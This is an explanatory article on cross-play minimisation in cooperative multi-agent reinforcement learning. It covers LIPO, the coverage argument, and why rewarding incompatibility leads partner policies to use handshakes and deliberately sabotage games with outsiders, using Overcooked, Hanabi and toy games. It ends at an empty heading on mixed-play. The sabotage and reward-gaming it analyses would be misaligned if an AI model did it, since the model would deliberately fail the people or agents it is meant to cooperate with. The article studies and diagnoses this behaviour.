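# Self-sabotage in training partners made by minimising cross-play, and the remedies for it

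## What is incompatibility-based partner generation?

Incompatibility-based partner generation is a technique in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. It produces practice partners for an agent that will later have to cooperate with unfamiliar people or programs. Each new partner is rewarded for doing well with a copy of itself and badly with the other partners in the set. The reasoning is that two partners that do well with their own copies but badly with each other are probably doing the task in different ways.

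The setting is a cooperative game. In the two-player version, both players act at each step, the environment moves to a new state, and the players receive one shared reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense. Each player follows a policy, which gives the probability of each available action given what the player observes. The expected return J(A, B) is the average total reward that policies A and B earn together in an episode, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

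Overcooked, a cooking video game that researchers have turned into a standard test, is a concrete example. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put onions in a pot, fill a dish with the soup and deliver it to a counter, as many times as they can before time runs out. One cook might stay by the stove while the other fetches and delivers, or each might make whole soups alone. In the Coordination Ring layout, where space is tight, they also have to avoid bumping into each other. Several arrangements work about equally well, provided that both cooks follow the same one. A convention is a joint policy of this kind, one particular way for a team to solve a task that has several solutions. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, take the word from older work on coordination, including the philosopher David Lewis's, where it means "an arbitrary solution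 to a recurring coordination problem".

The usual way to train a team is self-play, in which all the players follow the same joint policy and training adjusts it until no player could raise the score by changing alone. The team can be very good, but its members have practised only in the situations their own habits lead to. Suppose self-play settles on a convention in which the second cook always brings onions from the right. A human who brings them from the left puts the first cook in a situation that never came up in training, and the first cook's response may be useless. When Sarkar and colleagues had 25 people play Coordination Ring with a self-play agent, the pairs averaged 2.08 dishes a round. A separate group of eight people, each playing with an expert human, averaged 3.25. Complaints about the agent included blocking the way and freezing.

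Cross-play is a game between players from separately trained joint policies, and the word also refers to the score in such a game. If a team has a high self-play score and a low cross-play score, its skill depends on its private convention. Zero-shot coordination is the research problem of doing well in cross-play with partners never met in training. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) recount in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* that the original formulation required these partners to come from the same training algorithm as the agent, while later work also allows people and partners from other methods.

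A common remedy is to generate a set of partners first, then train an ego agent, the one that will face the strangers, to play well with all of them. An ego agent that has practised with cooks who bring onions from either side has a chance of coping with whichever kind it meets. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) argues against separating the two stages, saying that partners generated without regard to what the ego agent still cannot do will cover too little. With either approach, the partners have to differ in ways that matter to the task, so researchers must decide what counts as a difference.

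### Why differences in action statistics mislead

Older methods used statistical measures of how much policies differ. Trajectory Diversity compares how likely each full course of play is under two policies. ADAP compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action in each state, and rewards a set of policies for differing widely in these probabilities. Both measures take little compute, and neither uses the task's reward.

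Statistical measures of diversity have a serious gap, because they can count differences that don't matter to a partner. Sarkar and colleagues describe two Overcooked teams that divide the work identically and differ only in the paths the cooks walk. Their action statistics differ at many states, so the pair scores high on a statistical measure. Yet the teams make soup just as fast after swapping a cook, so an ego agent that has practised with one gains almost nothing from practising with the other. Researchers who don't work on cooperation have made the same complaint. In *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, Fu, Du and colleagues found that policies that look the same to the eye can still score high on existing diversity measures.

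The failure is easy to count in a toy game called Blind Bandits. Two players each take k steps, going left or right at each step without seeing what the other does. The team earns a reward S if the first player's first step is left and the second player's last step is left. It earns a different reward G if the first player's first step is right, the second player's last step is right, and every other step by either player is left. Anything else earns nothing. With k = 3, there are 64 possible joint sequences, of which 16 earn S, one earns G, and 47 earn nothing.

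All the policies that earn S are compatible with one another, because only two of the six steps matter and they agree on those, but none is compatible with the policy that earns G. A useful set of two partners therefore has one of each. However, two S policies can count as diverse on a statistical measure just by differing on the four free steps. Sarkar and colleagues trained pairs of policies with ADAP's diversity term, over ten runs with k = 3, and both policies in a pair almost always learned to earn S. Giving diversity more weight occasionally produced a policy that earned G, but made training less stable.

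At the start of ordinary learning, when both players act at random, going left first is worth S/2 on average, because the second player ends with left half the time. Going right first is worth only G/32, because all five remaining steps have to be correct. Unless G is more than sixteen times S, the first updates push the team towards S and make the G convention even rarer. Finding it requires some outside pressure on the two steps that matter.

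### The LIPO objective

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, proposed using the task's own reward for this. Their method, LIPO, trains each partner A in a population to maximise

J(A, A) − α × (the highest cross-play score of A with any other partner B).

The first term is the self-play score, which keeps the partner competent. The second is a penalty with weight α, which makes the partner incompatible with the rest. Methods that use both terms are called cross-play minimisation. During cross-play games, the sign of the reward is in effect reversed, because whatever the mixed team earns counts against the partner being trained.

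The penalty uses the highest cross-play score rather than the average, so compatibility with a single existing partner is enough to incur it in full. If it used the average, a newcomer to a large population could duplicate one partner and receive only a small penalty, provided it failed with all the others. Finding the maximum adds computing time because it requires cross-play games against every other partner at every training step. Loo and colleagues add that training can be unstable because LIPO trains the whole population at once, so each partner is trained to differ from others that are still changing.

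Blind Bandits shows the objective working as intended. Suppose the first partner has settled on S, and α is 1. Every other policy that earns S in self-play also earns S with the first partner, so its net score is zero, and varying the four free steps no longer helps. The G policy earns G in self-play and nothing in cross-play, so its net score is G. When Sarkar and colleagues trained a second policy this way, it consistently converged to G. The example favours the method, however, because neither player can see the other's moves and use them to identify the partner, as players can in most games of interest.

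Charakorn and colleagues proved that incompatible policies are not similar. Suppose two policies are similar, meaning that with the same partner, every course of play is equally likely under both to within some small fraction ε. The expected return is the average return over courses of play, weighted by their probabilities. If rewards are never negative, replacing one policy with the other can therefore lower the expected return by at most the fraction ε. A larger drop means that the two policies were not that similar.

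The theorem guarantees that policies with low cross-play behave differently, but policies can also behave differently and still work well together, as the two walking routes show. Charakorn and colleagues thought some of this compatible variation was useful too, so they added an optional training term to encourage it. Each policy receives a random number as an extra input and is rewarded for acting so that an observer could work out the number from its actions. In a task where two players have to meet at a landmark, this made each partner's paths more varied. The partners found all the landmarks with or without the extra term, so the division into different solutions came from the cross-play penalty. The theorem also does not show why two policies fail together. They may divide the work differently, or there may be some less interesting reason.

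Charakorn and colleagues compared LIPO with earlier methods on two versions each of that rendezvous task and a one-step matrix game. LIPO found more of the available solutions in all four cases. It was also better at finding solutions with lower rewards than the best one. These matter because a stranger may well have settled on one of them, and plain self-play gives agents no reason to look for them.

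In a version of Overcooked with several recipes, a single run produced eight partners with recognisable recipe preferences. One made chopped onion, another tomato and lettuce salad, and another any of the single-ingredient dishes. Some preferences overlapped, with two partners preferring tomato and carrot salad and two preferring chopped lettuce. The partners in each pair may differ in how they share the work, but their recipe preferences alone cannot show whether they do. Ego agents trained with such populations were more robust than those trained with the baseline populations. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2025), in *n-LIPO*, later extended both the method and the proof to teams of more than two, and found varied winning strategies in StarCraft battles that have only one goal.

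Other groups arrived at similar objectives around the same time. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman et al., 2023) also measured variety by the returns that partners earn together. Its learner outperformed learners from earlier partner-generation methods when paired with unfamiliar, near-optimal partners.

### The coverage argument

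The theorem explains why low cross-play is a sign of difference, but not why an ego agent should need a set of mutually incompatible partners. Sarkar and colleagues argue for this, starting from the unfamiliar partners the agent might meet at test time. Let D be the set of generated conventions. Each convention that might turn up at test time has a best match in D, the member that scores highest with it. The coverage of D is the average of these highest scores, weighted by how likely each test convention is. Coverage is high when every likely test convention has at least one good match in D.

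Now add a new convention N to the set. For every possible stranger the best match is now a choice from a larger set, so it cannot get worse. And there is one stranger for whom the improvement is easy to work out, namely one who follows N itself. Before the addition, the best score available with that stranger was the highest cross-play score between N and any member of D. After it, the set contains N, and the score is at least N's self-play score. If p(N) is the probability that the stranger follows N, then

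coverage after ≥ coverage before + p(N) × (self-play score of N − highest cross-play score of N with D).

Suppose N earns 10 with its own copy and at most 4 with any existing partner, and one stranger in twenty follows N. Adding N raises coverage by at least 0.05 × 6, or 0.3. For a convention that already earns 10 with some member of D, this guaranteed minimum is zero, no matter how different its actions look.

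The quantity in brackets is the LIPO objective with α set to 1. Sarkar and colleagues build their set one partner at a time, so each new partner's cross-play is measured only with earlier partners, whereas LIPO compares every partner with all the others. Allowing for that difference, summing the bracket over the set gives the quantity that cross-play minimisation maximises. The argument covers only α = 1, but in practice α is tuned. Sarkar and colleagues used 1.0 in Blind Bandits and 0.5 in Overcooked, and they warn that too high a value makes the two terms conflict and destabilises training.

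The objective has a respectable derivation, but it maximises a sum of lower bounds rather than coverage itself, so a set of partners can score higher while covering less. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) gives a small example in which players walk to the corner cells of a grid. The ego agent needs a set of four partners, one for each corner. A rival set covers only two of the corners, with two partners for each. LIPO's objective gives the complete set a score of 36 − 48α and the rival set 40 − 40α. The rival set scores higher at every positive α, so tuning α cannot correct the ranking, and an ego agent trained on the rival set might not know how to respond to a partner heading for one of the missing corners. The measure of Rahman et al. has the same defect.

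The objective also departs from the derivation by leaving out p(N). When the strangers are people, it is impractical to sample them often enough during training to estimate this probability. But leaving it out amounts to assuming that all conventions are equally likely to turn up, so a wide gap between self-play and cross-play counts as much in a convention that no stranger would ever follow as in one that half of them use. Training can then produce wide gaps in whatever way is easiest. As Sarkar and colleagues point out, a partner that learns to recognise outsiders and ruin the game for them has a wide gap and a very low p(N), and the objective rewards it just as it would reward a new way of making soup.

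## Why does rewarding low cross-play produce handshakes and sabotage?

During training, a policy receives observations but no label identifying its partner. The training program computes the reward afterwards and reverses its sign if the partner came from an earlier convention. Making soup is therefore the best thing to do in one kind of game and the worst in the other. If the observations differ between the two kinds of game, the policy can use that difference to act differently in each, and training reinforces any use of it that raises the objective.

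### Reversed rewards in unfamiliar states

Suppose the new policy meets some observation s times in an average self-play game and x times in an average cross-play game. Suppose also that some helpful action at that point adds v to the team's score, whoever the partner is. Taking the action then adds

(s − αx) × v

to the objective. If the observation is equally common in both kinds of game and α is below 1, helping pays. If it is more than 1/α times as common in cross-play, refusing to help pays. With α at 0.5, that means more than twice as common. And if the observation never comes up in self-play, s is zero and refusing pays at any positive α.

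Many observations never come up in self-play, because a trained team reaches only a small part of the states that the game allows. Its self-play score is an average over the games it plays, so what the policy would do in other states has no effect on the score. Sarkar and colleagues describe a strong self-play policy as "under-specified" at many states for this reason. The network still produces an action in those states, but self-play has done nothing to make it a good one.

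In plain self-play training, the policy behaves arbitrarily in these neglected states, like a cook who freezes when onions arrive from the wrong side. The cross-play penalty adds games with earlier partners, which reach some of these states and give the policy a training signal there. In states that only cross-play reaches, that signal always favours a lower score, so the policy learns sabotage. Sabotage here means acting against the shared reward despite knowing a better action.

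Two teams that work in the same way may pass through much the same states, which leaves little to tell them apart. Players can create a difference with a handshake, an early action used to reveal whether the other player follows the same convention. Sarkar and colleagues give an example from Overcooked, in which the blue cook starts the game by putting a plate in an odd place. A green cook from the same convention picks it up, and the two go on to make soup. A green cook from another convention leaves the plate there and keeps fetching onions, so the blue cook stops helping.

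The exchange takes a few seconds in self-play, but in cross-play it can bring the score close to zero, even if both conventions divide the cooking the same way. Sarkar and colleagues hypothesise that this kind of recognition is why cross-play minimisation goes wrong in general. The clearest support comes from games simpler than Overcooked.

### The press-and-work game

A two-step game is small enough to work out by hand. In the first step, each player presses a button, L or R, and sees which one the other pressed. In the second step, each player chooses Work or Idle. The team earns 1 if both work and nothing otherwise, whichever buttons they pressed. The existing policy presses L and then always works.

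There is only one way to do this task, so a good method for generating partners should find nothing new. A copy of the existing policy earns 1 in self-play and 1 in cross-play, so its objective is 1 − α. A policy that presses R and then always works gets the same scores.

Another policy presses R, and idles only when it pressed R and its partner pressed L. The table lists what it does in the second step.

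| Own button | Partner's button | Second step | When this happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | R | Work | Every self-play game |
| R | L | Idle | Every game with the existing policy |
| L | R | Work | Never |
| L | L | Work | Never |

This policy scores 1 with its copy and 0 with the existing policy, so its objective is 1, the highest value possible in this game. A new and wholly incompatible way of doing the task would have reached the same value. Self-play depends only on the first row of the table, so changing the second row from Work to Idle leaves the self-play score unchanged and removes the whole penalty.

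Training can find this policy even when the new policy starts with even odds on every choice. From that start, raising its probability of working after the partner presses R by a small amount δ raises the objective by 0.5δ. Raising its probability of working after the partner presses L by the same amount changes the objective by (0.5 − α)δ, because the existing policy always presses L, which makes L more common in cross-play than in self-play. For any α above 0.5, the first update therefore makes the new policy more likely to work after an R and less likely to work after an L. Pressing R then also becomes the better choice, because a copy of the new policy now works more often after an R than after an L, while the existing policy works whatever it sees.

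With a smaller α, the first update makes working more likely in both cases, and the outcome depends more on how training goes. Suppose a policy always works and presses R with probability q. If it starts to idle whenever it pressed R and its partner pressed L, it avoids part of the penalty but also ruins the self-play games in which two copies press different buttons. The change is a net gain only when q is above 1 − α/2, which is three-quarters at α = 0.5, so a handshake works only if the policy performs it fairly consistently.

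### How much a signal can cost

The buttons so far are free, but an expensive signal can pay too. Suppose that any game in which someone presses R costs the team c. The handshaking policy now earns 1 − c in self-play and −c in cross-play, so its objective is

(1 − c) − α × (−c) = 1 − (1 − α)c.

For α below 1, this beats the honest copy's 1 − α as long as c is below α/(1 − α). That limit is a third of a point at α = 0.25 and a full point, the entire value of the task, at α = 0.5. When α is 1 or more, there is no limit. The limits are this high because the press also lowers the cross-play score, which raises the objective and offsets part of the loss in self-play.

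In Overcooked a team cannot deliver fewer than zero dishes, so sabotage stops improving the objective once the cross-play score reaches zero, but a handshake can still raise the objective by a wide margin. If a pair delivers five dishes in self-play and would deliver five with an earlier partner, playing honestly at α = 0.5 gives an objective of 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. A handshake that brings cross-play down to zero does better as long as it reduces the pair's self-play score by less than 2.5 dishes, and moving one plate reduces it by far less than that.

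Sarkar and colleagues designed a small game called Balance Beam to expose the problem. Two players stand on a line of five places. In each of two turns, both must move one or two places, and they earn a point if they land on the same one. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty, so it is never a sensible move. The first policy, trained by ordinary self-play, reached the perfect score of 2. They then trained a second policy with α at 0.3 and no safeguard. A player stepped off the line in 16% of cross-play games. The second policy averaged −0.392 in cross-play and only 1.616 in self-play. Sarkar and colleagues take the lost self-play points as a sign that the policy plays poor moves in some states to establish a handshake.

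These scores come to about 1.73 on the training objective. Duplicating the first policy would have scored less, at 2 − 0.3 × 2, or 1.4. But a policy that Sarkar and colleagues obtained with mixed-play, their remedy for handshakes, scored 2.0 in self-play and 0.2 in cross-play, which comes to 1.94 on the same objective. Plain cross-play minimisation therefore produced sabotage even though an honest convention would have scored higher on its own objective. This suggests that the problem is partly how easily training reaches sabotage.

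A task may have too few genuinely different strategies for each partner to have its own. Loo and colleagues used LIPO to train eight partners for the rendezvous task, which has only four landmarks. They also put a boundary around the area and ended the game whenever a player crossed it. On average, 59% of cross-play games ended that way. Some of these exits may have been plain bad play rather than sabotage. The LIPO partners averaged 2.12 in self-play, while partners from two methods with safeguards averaged 21.50 and 30.67, so it is hard to know how many of the exits depended on recognising the other player.

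A policy can also learn a new convention and still sabotage. Two policies that have different conventions and don't sabotage usually score something together, if only by accident, and the objective subtracts α for each point. So a policy that has found a new way of making soup can improve its objective further by ruining the games in which it recognises an outsider. A partner that uses a handshake may therefore still be useful for training.

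### The effect on coverage

In the press-and-work game, the handshaking policy has a gap of 1 between self-play and cross-play, the widest possible. But the coverage bound multiplies this gap by p(N), which here is the probability that a stranger will press R and then refuse to work with anyone who pressed L. If one stranger in a thousand does this, the guaranteed gain is 0.001. The existing policy already gets the maximum score with every stranger who simply works, so it can't do better with them.

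An ego agent trained with both policies would learn to press R and then work. This works with both practice partners, but the part of training that went into learning to press R doesn't improve the agent's play with anyone who works regardless of the buttons.

The argument assumes that strangers are unlikely to be saboteurs, but the objective does not include this assumption. Rahman et al. restrict their test partners to those with whom some policy can score above a chosen threshold, reasoning that partners nobody can work with are improbable in practice. That restriction alone would still admit a handshaking partner, because it scores very well with a copy of itself. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) go further in *ROTATE* and assume that test partners act in good faith towards the shared task. People do sometimes stop helping a partner who ignores them, so p(N) is above zero for some policies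 of this general kind, but it is much harder to imagine a person making cooperation depend on one particular plate in one particular spot.

### Visibility, memory and length

If the buttons are hidden in the press-and-work game, the handshake fails, because a policy that presses R and then idles also idles with its own copy. Let w be the overall probability that the policy works. Its self-play score is w², because both copies have to work, and its cross-play score is w. The objective is therefore w² − αw. For any α below 1, working every time is best and gives 1 − α, so no policy can reach the score of 1 that the handshaking policy gets when the buttons are visible.

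The same reasoning applies whenever a player can see neither its partner's actions nor their effects. The player's observations then depend only on its own actions and chance, so it can't use them to tell who its partner is. A policy can therefore lower its cross-play score only through the same actions it uses with its own copy. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that handshakes are impossible in such games, including Blind Bandits.

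Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, used a similar restriction to simplify their analysis of one version of STORM, a grid game in which players collect coloured coins and score by meeting with matching ones. They removed the partner's position from each player's observations to rule out strategies that react to the partner. Hiding the partner would not be enough in other games. In Overcooked, for example, the blue cook could still see whether the plate had moved even if the green cook were invisible. Some sabotage would also remain possible without handshakes, since Lauffer and colleagues give an example that needs no signal.

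A policy can sometimes test its partner without memory. The plate stays on the counter, so the current state of the kitchen shows what the partner failed to do. In the press-and-work game, a policy without memory can use the buttons as a test only if they are still visible in the second step. A policy with memory can use anything the partner has done since the start of the game, even if it left no trace.

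Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints. The team builds five stacks of cards in order, for up to 25 points, and three misplayed cards end the game with a score of zero. All actions are public, so players have plenty to remember. In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) trained policies with memory to differ from a repulser, a fixed existing policy. In their baseline, a quarter of the training games paired the new policy with the repulser and inverted the rewards, which corresponds to an α of one third. Across four repulsers, the new policies averaged 23.8 to 23.9 points in self-play and at most 0.01 with their repulsers. The self-play scores were less than half a point below those of policies that Cui and colleagues trained with a safeguard, so whatever recognition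 the new policies used lowered their scores only slightly.

The baseline policies did badly with other agents too, although training had penalised success with only one of them. When Cui and colleagues tested one policy per repulser against all the other agents, most pairings scored below two points, though three scored roughly eight to ten. Cui and colleagues conclude that the policies sabotage when the partner is not a copy of themselves. Similarly, the handshaking policy in the press-and-work game never had to identify the existing policy in particular, and it idles with anyone who presses L, including a stranger who was about to work.

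Longer games favour handshakes. Suppose the players in the press-and-work game choose between Work and Idle n times after pressing the buttons, and can get a reward of 1 each time. The handshaking policy can now ruin n rewards with a single signal, so the most reward it can lose by signalling before the handshake stops being worthwhile rises to nα/(1 − α). One wasted move is a large part of the score in a two-turn game such as Balance Beam, but hardly noticeable in a long game of Overcooked.

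When a game is longer and players remember past moves, there are also many more situations that self-play never reaches. Wang and colleagues built a five-step game in which two players earn a point at each step by matching H with H or T with T. Either player can also choose S, which loses the team a point and ends the game at once. Both players see all previous moves. There are 341 possible histories after which the game is still going, counting the empty one at the start, but a pair that always plays the same way passes through only five of them. With a sixth step, there would be 1,365 such histories, and the pair would pass through six.

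Wang and colleagues trained a partner in this game to score well with its best response, a policy that scores as high as possible with that partner, and badly with the ego agent. The objective was the first score minus the second, which has the same form as cross-play minimisation with α at 1. In more than a third of the 341 histories, the last partner from training chose S with near certainty.

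## How can sabotage be told from genuine incompatibility?

In the five-step game of Wang and colleagues, choosing S can never help, so anyone who looks at the policy can see the sabotage. Most games have no such action, and the score alone is little help in telling sabotage from incompatibility. Lauffer and colleagues produced two very low scores in Cramped Room, a small Overcooked kitchen where a good team scores 240. Partners trained by cross-play minimisation without a safeguard averaged 1.25 with each other, because they stood in front of the plate dispenser and nobody could finish a dish. In another experiment, a partner trained to find weaknesses in a self-play agent brought the score down to 4.6 by walking round the kitchen counterclockwise. The self-play agent had learned to pass its partner clockwise, so each cook stood waiting for the other to move.

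A cook who walks counterclockwise and a cook who blocks the dispenser get almost equally bad cross-play scores. The first has a sensible way of working and should cooperate well with others who walk the same way, but nobody can make soup with the second.

A low cross-play score can have three causes. The players may follow incompatible conventions. One may be brittle, like the cook who freezes when onions arrive from the wrong side. Or one may fail deliberately. These causes can combine. The two cooks who met head-on did have different habits, but a less brittle self-play agent would have stepped aside.

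Brittleness alone can cause very low cross-play scores. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve Hanabi agents by self-play, varying the random seed (the starting point for a training run) and the network design. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their own copies and 2.52 with one another, although nothing in their training had rewarded failure. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) paired trained agents with SmartBot, a program written by hand on the assumption that its teammates follow its own rules. SmartBot crashed in every game because the trained agents made moves that its code treated as impossible. After some simple repairs, the pairs scored zero.

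### Two definitions of sabotage

Cui and colleagues set three informal criteria for a new policy trained to differ from a repulser. It should be skilled, with a self-play score close to the best known. It should be truly diverse, with a different strategy that a person can preferably describe, such as defending where the repulser attacks. And it should be reasonable, meaning that it does not sabotage and avoids arbitrary conventions that another run of the same training method would be unlikely to find. They admit that they have no method that can recognise unreasonable policies in every game.

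Lauffer and colleagues define self-sabotage more narrowly, as an agent acting against its own incentive in the underlying game because of an added training objective. In a cooperative game, that incentive is the shared reward with its original sign. They also formalise the idea as a constraint that a policy must be a best response to at least one possible partner.

The two approaches give different answers for a small game in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, by Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025). Two players each choose one of three actions without seeing the other's choice. They earn 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, and lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either chooses the third, they earn 1. A team that always chooses the first action and a team that always chooses the second each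 earn 2 in self-play, but a pair with one player from each team loses 2.

Neither team sabotages under the narrower definition, because each action is the best reply to a partner who chooses the same action. The reasonableness criterion excludes both. The game favours neither action, so a separate training run could just as easily settle on either.

The narrower definition seems more useful for working out why a particular pair failed. People settle on arbitrary conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, and an ego agent may need practice with more than one. It has much less to learn from a partner that refuses to cooperate.

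Even so, the narrower definition can be hard to apply, because whether an action lowers the score often depends on what the partner does. In the press-and-work game, idling loses a point if the partner works but makes no difference if the partner idles too. A clear test needs an action that is bad with practically any partner.

### Misplayed cards in Hanabi

Hanabi, the card game in which players cannot see their own hands, has such an action. Its 50-card deck has five colours, each with three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The players try to build a stack from 1 to 5 in each colour. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards.

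On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint uses one of eight tokens and points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in the partner's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. A played card goes on its colour's stack if it is the next one needed. Otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

Suppose a player knows from a hint that one of its cards is a 5, and no stack has got beyond 2. Playing that card is certain to fail and would lose both a life and the only 5 of that colour. A less damaging move is always available, because the player can discard another card if the team has fewer than eight hint tokens, or give a hint if it has all eight.

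Bard and colleagues give a team zero for losing its three lives, as does a newer benchmark, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). Bard and colleagues note that much of the earlier research let teams keep the points they had already made, and they found that the choice matters a great deal when unfamiliar agents play together.

Scoring a game as zero when the team loses all its lives makes honest failures look worse. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play with a self-play agent, and the pairs lost all their lives in 85% of the games. They averaged 9.15 points because this experiment let teams keep the points they had scored. If those games had counted as zero, the average could not have been above 3.75. A cross-play score close to zero under that rule therefore shows that nearly every game ended with all lives lost, which can happen even when both players are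 trying.

### The worst-response experiment

Cui and colleagues looked for sabotage in their reward-inverting baseline, which they call self-play worst response. The baseline is a simpler version of LIPO, and its training games never switch between self-play and cross-play partway through.

They used four repulsers. Rank Bot prefers hints about rank, and Color Bot prefers hints about colour. Clone Bot learned from records of human games. OBL was trained with off-belief learning, which discourages private signals. They trained three policies against each repulser, each with a different seed, for a total of twelve.

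| Repulser | Self-play | Cross-play with repulser | Cards played per game that were known to be unplayable | Cross-play between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 23.86 | 0.00 | 2.36 | 0.64 |
| Color Bot | 23.90 | 0.01 | 1.14 | 1.36 |
| Clone Bot | 23.90 | 0.00 | 2.17 | 6.22 |
| OBL | 23.82 | 0.00 | 2.04 | 3.39 |

The method succeeded completely on the two columns of scores that training optimised. The policies had also learned their own conventions. Cui and colleagues tabulated how often each action followed each of the partner's actions, and the policies' habits differed clearly from those of their repulsers. The remaining columns and some further measurements make it very hard to believe that these conventions were simply incompatible, though that would have been a reasonable conclusion from the tabulated habits and the cross-play scores alone.

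### Counting harmful plays

The most direct test is to count actions that have no good explanation other than sabotage. Cui and colleagues counted the cards a player played even though the information revealed so far showed that they could not go on a stack. They describe these plays as "knowing", which refers to the information the player had, so counting them does not require finding an intention inside the network.

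A game can contain at most three such plays, because the third lost life ends it. Over 1,000 games per pair, the worst-response policies averaged between 1.14 and 2.36 such plays per game with their repulsers. OBL makes about one every 18 games when paired with a copy of itself, which Cui and colleagues attribute to mistakes and risky bets. Policies they trained with a safeguard averaged no more than one every ten games.

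The worst-response policies also averaged 1.57 with the bots they had not been trained to oppose. A special reaction to the repulser's style would not explain this.

The lowest figure, for the policies trained against Color Bot, understates the problem. Learning that a card is a 5 often shows that it is unplayable, but learning that it is red usually does not, so a player whose partner mostly hints at colours seldom knows enough for a bad play to be counted. According to Cui and colleagues, the policy trained against Color Bot plays cards it has had no hint about. At the start of a game only the 1s are playable, and they make up 15 of the 50 cards, so a blind play fails about 70% of the time. The strict count leaves out these blind plays, even though they are terrible.

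The strict count is best read as a minimum, but counting every failed gamble as sabotage would overstate the problem. Bard and colleagues observe that even beginners confidently play cards they have only partly identified, trusting that their partner gave the hint for a reason. Some of these plays will fail with an unfamiliar partner without being sabotage.

It is also specific to Hanabi. For other games, researchers have to find another plainly harmful action, such as stepping off the line in Balance Beam, and there may not be one. Loo and colleagues write that sabotage is hard to define in more complex games, so they tested for it in the rendezvous task with an added boundary.

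Lauffer and colleagues altered a game for the same purpose. In their version of STORM, the coin-collecting game, both players lose 0.1 at every step in which either stands on the top-left square. A player that keeps going there in cross-play is almost certainly sabotaging, but counting visits to the square may miss other kinds of sabotage. In a different version of STORM, for example, adversaries brought the score to zero by collecting no coins.

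### Finding out who causes the failure

Two players who misunderstand each other should, on average, each do about half the damage. In the Hanabi experiment, the worst-response policies' own plays accounted for 2.67 of the three lives lost per game. Cui and colleagues found that policies trained with a safeguard accounted for 1.42, close to half.

This measure includes the blind plays that the strict count leaves out. The four counts in the table average 1.93, so if the two measures cover the same games, about 0.7 of a life per game was lost on cards that were not certain to fail.

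But the player who loses a life did not always cause the mistake. Hu and colleagues describe two self-play agents that attach different meanings to a hint about one of the colours. One gives the hint to mean "discard your first card", and the other reads it as "play your second card". If that card doesn't fit, the player who followed the hint loses the life, even though it did what its own convention required.

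A saboteur could exploit this by giving hints it expects its partner to misread. The partner would then lose the lives, and the saboteur would pass both this test and the count of unplayable cards. The worst-response policies didn't need this strategy because they could end the game by playing bad cards themselves. A training objective that penalised obviously bad plays might well produce it.

### Playing with third parties

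Two players whose conventions clash may each still do reasonably well with another partner. Among the four repulsers, Rank Bot and Color Bot averaged only 4.77 points together, but Color Bot and OBL averaged 22.52, and the other pairings came in between. These bots can evidently cooperate with some partners they were not trained with.

The worst-response policies mostly scored poorly even with bots they had not been trained to oppose. Cui and colleagues paired all twelve policies with such bots, and among the 36 pairings the highest score is 3.30 and 29 are below one point. They also report a smaller set of scores, for one policy per repulser. The two sets don't quite agree, since Rank Bot averages about ten points with two of the policies in the smaller set.

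Such a result makes it unlikely that the policies are merely incompatible with their repulsers, but it cannot separate sabotage from brittleness, because the brittle self-play agents in Hu and colleagues also failed with nearly every partner. The count of unplayable cards is needed to tell the two apart. A brittle player can easily misread a hint and play the wrong card, but it has no obvious reason to play two cards per game that the hints have already ruled out.

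In some games, scores with third parties are more informative. For Balance Beam, Sarkar and colleagues wrote two simple test agents, one that tends to go left and one that tends to go right. Their first policy scored 0.384 with the left-biased agent and 1.368 with the right-biased one, out of a possible 2. The second policy, trained without a safeguard to differ from the first, scored 1.128 with the left-biased agent and −0.656 with the right-biased one.

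The good score with the left-biased agent suggests this policy had learned a convention the first policy lacked. But two players who only miss each other score zero, so an average below zero means somebody stepped off the line. We could not have identified either the new convention or the sabotage from the policy's low cross-play score alone.

### Comparing seeds

A final test is to compare policies trained the same way from different seeds. If the repulser's convention has one natural alternative, separate runs should find it, and their policies should be able to play together. If the policies depend on private signals, two runs are unlikely to learn the same ones.

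Worst-response policies trained against the same repulser scored poorly together, averaging between 0.64 and 6.22 points, compared with nearly 24 when paired with their own copies. Each average covers only three pairings, and the scores within it can vary widely. Of the three pairings trained against OBL, two scored zero and the other scored 10.16.

This is the weakest of the four tests. The self-play agents in Hu and colleagues had no incentive to fail, yet they averaged 2.52 with one another, which is within the same range. Low agreement also does not always go with harmful play. Even with the safeguard, the policies that Cui and colleagues trained against OBL and Color Bot averaged only 8.33 and 10.93 across seeds, although they almost never played a card known to be unplayable. A repulser may leave several good alternatives, and runs without sabotage can then settle on different ones.

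Agreement also depends heavily on details of training that have nothing to do with sabotage. Hu and colleagues raised the average score between their agents from 2.52 to 17.65 by training them to predict whether each card was playable. Bard and colleagues found that Rainbow, a learning method whose agents in this study remembered only the previous action, reached nearly the same strategy in every run. More recently, Forkel and colleagues trained Hanabi agents that played almost as well with agents from other runs as with their own copies. They used a standard training method and mainly increased the entropy bonus, which rewards agents for keeping their choice of actions random during training.

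A low score between seeds means little without a baseline. The natural baseline is ordinary self-play with the same algorithm and settings but no cross-play penalty. If agents from different self-play runs play well together and those from the penalised runs do not, the penalty is probably responsible, though it may have led the runs to different honest conventions rather than to sabotage.

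## How does mixed-play remove handshakes, and what does it cost?

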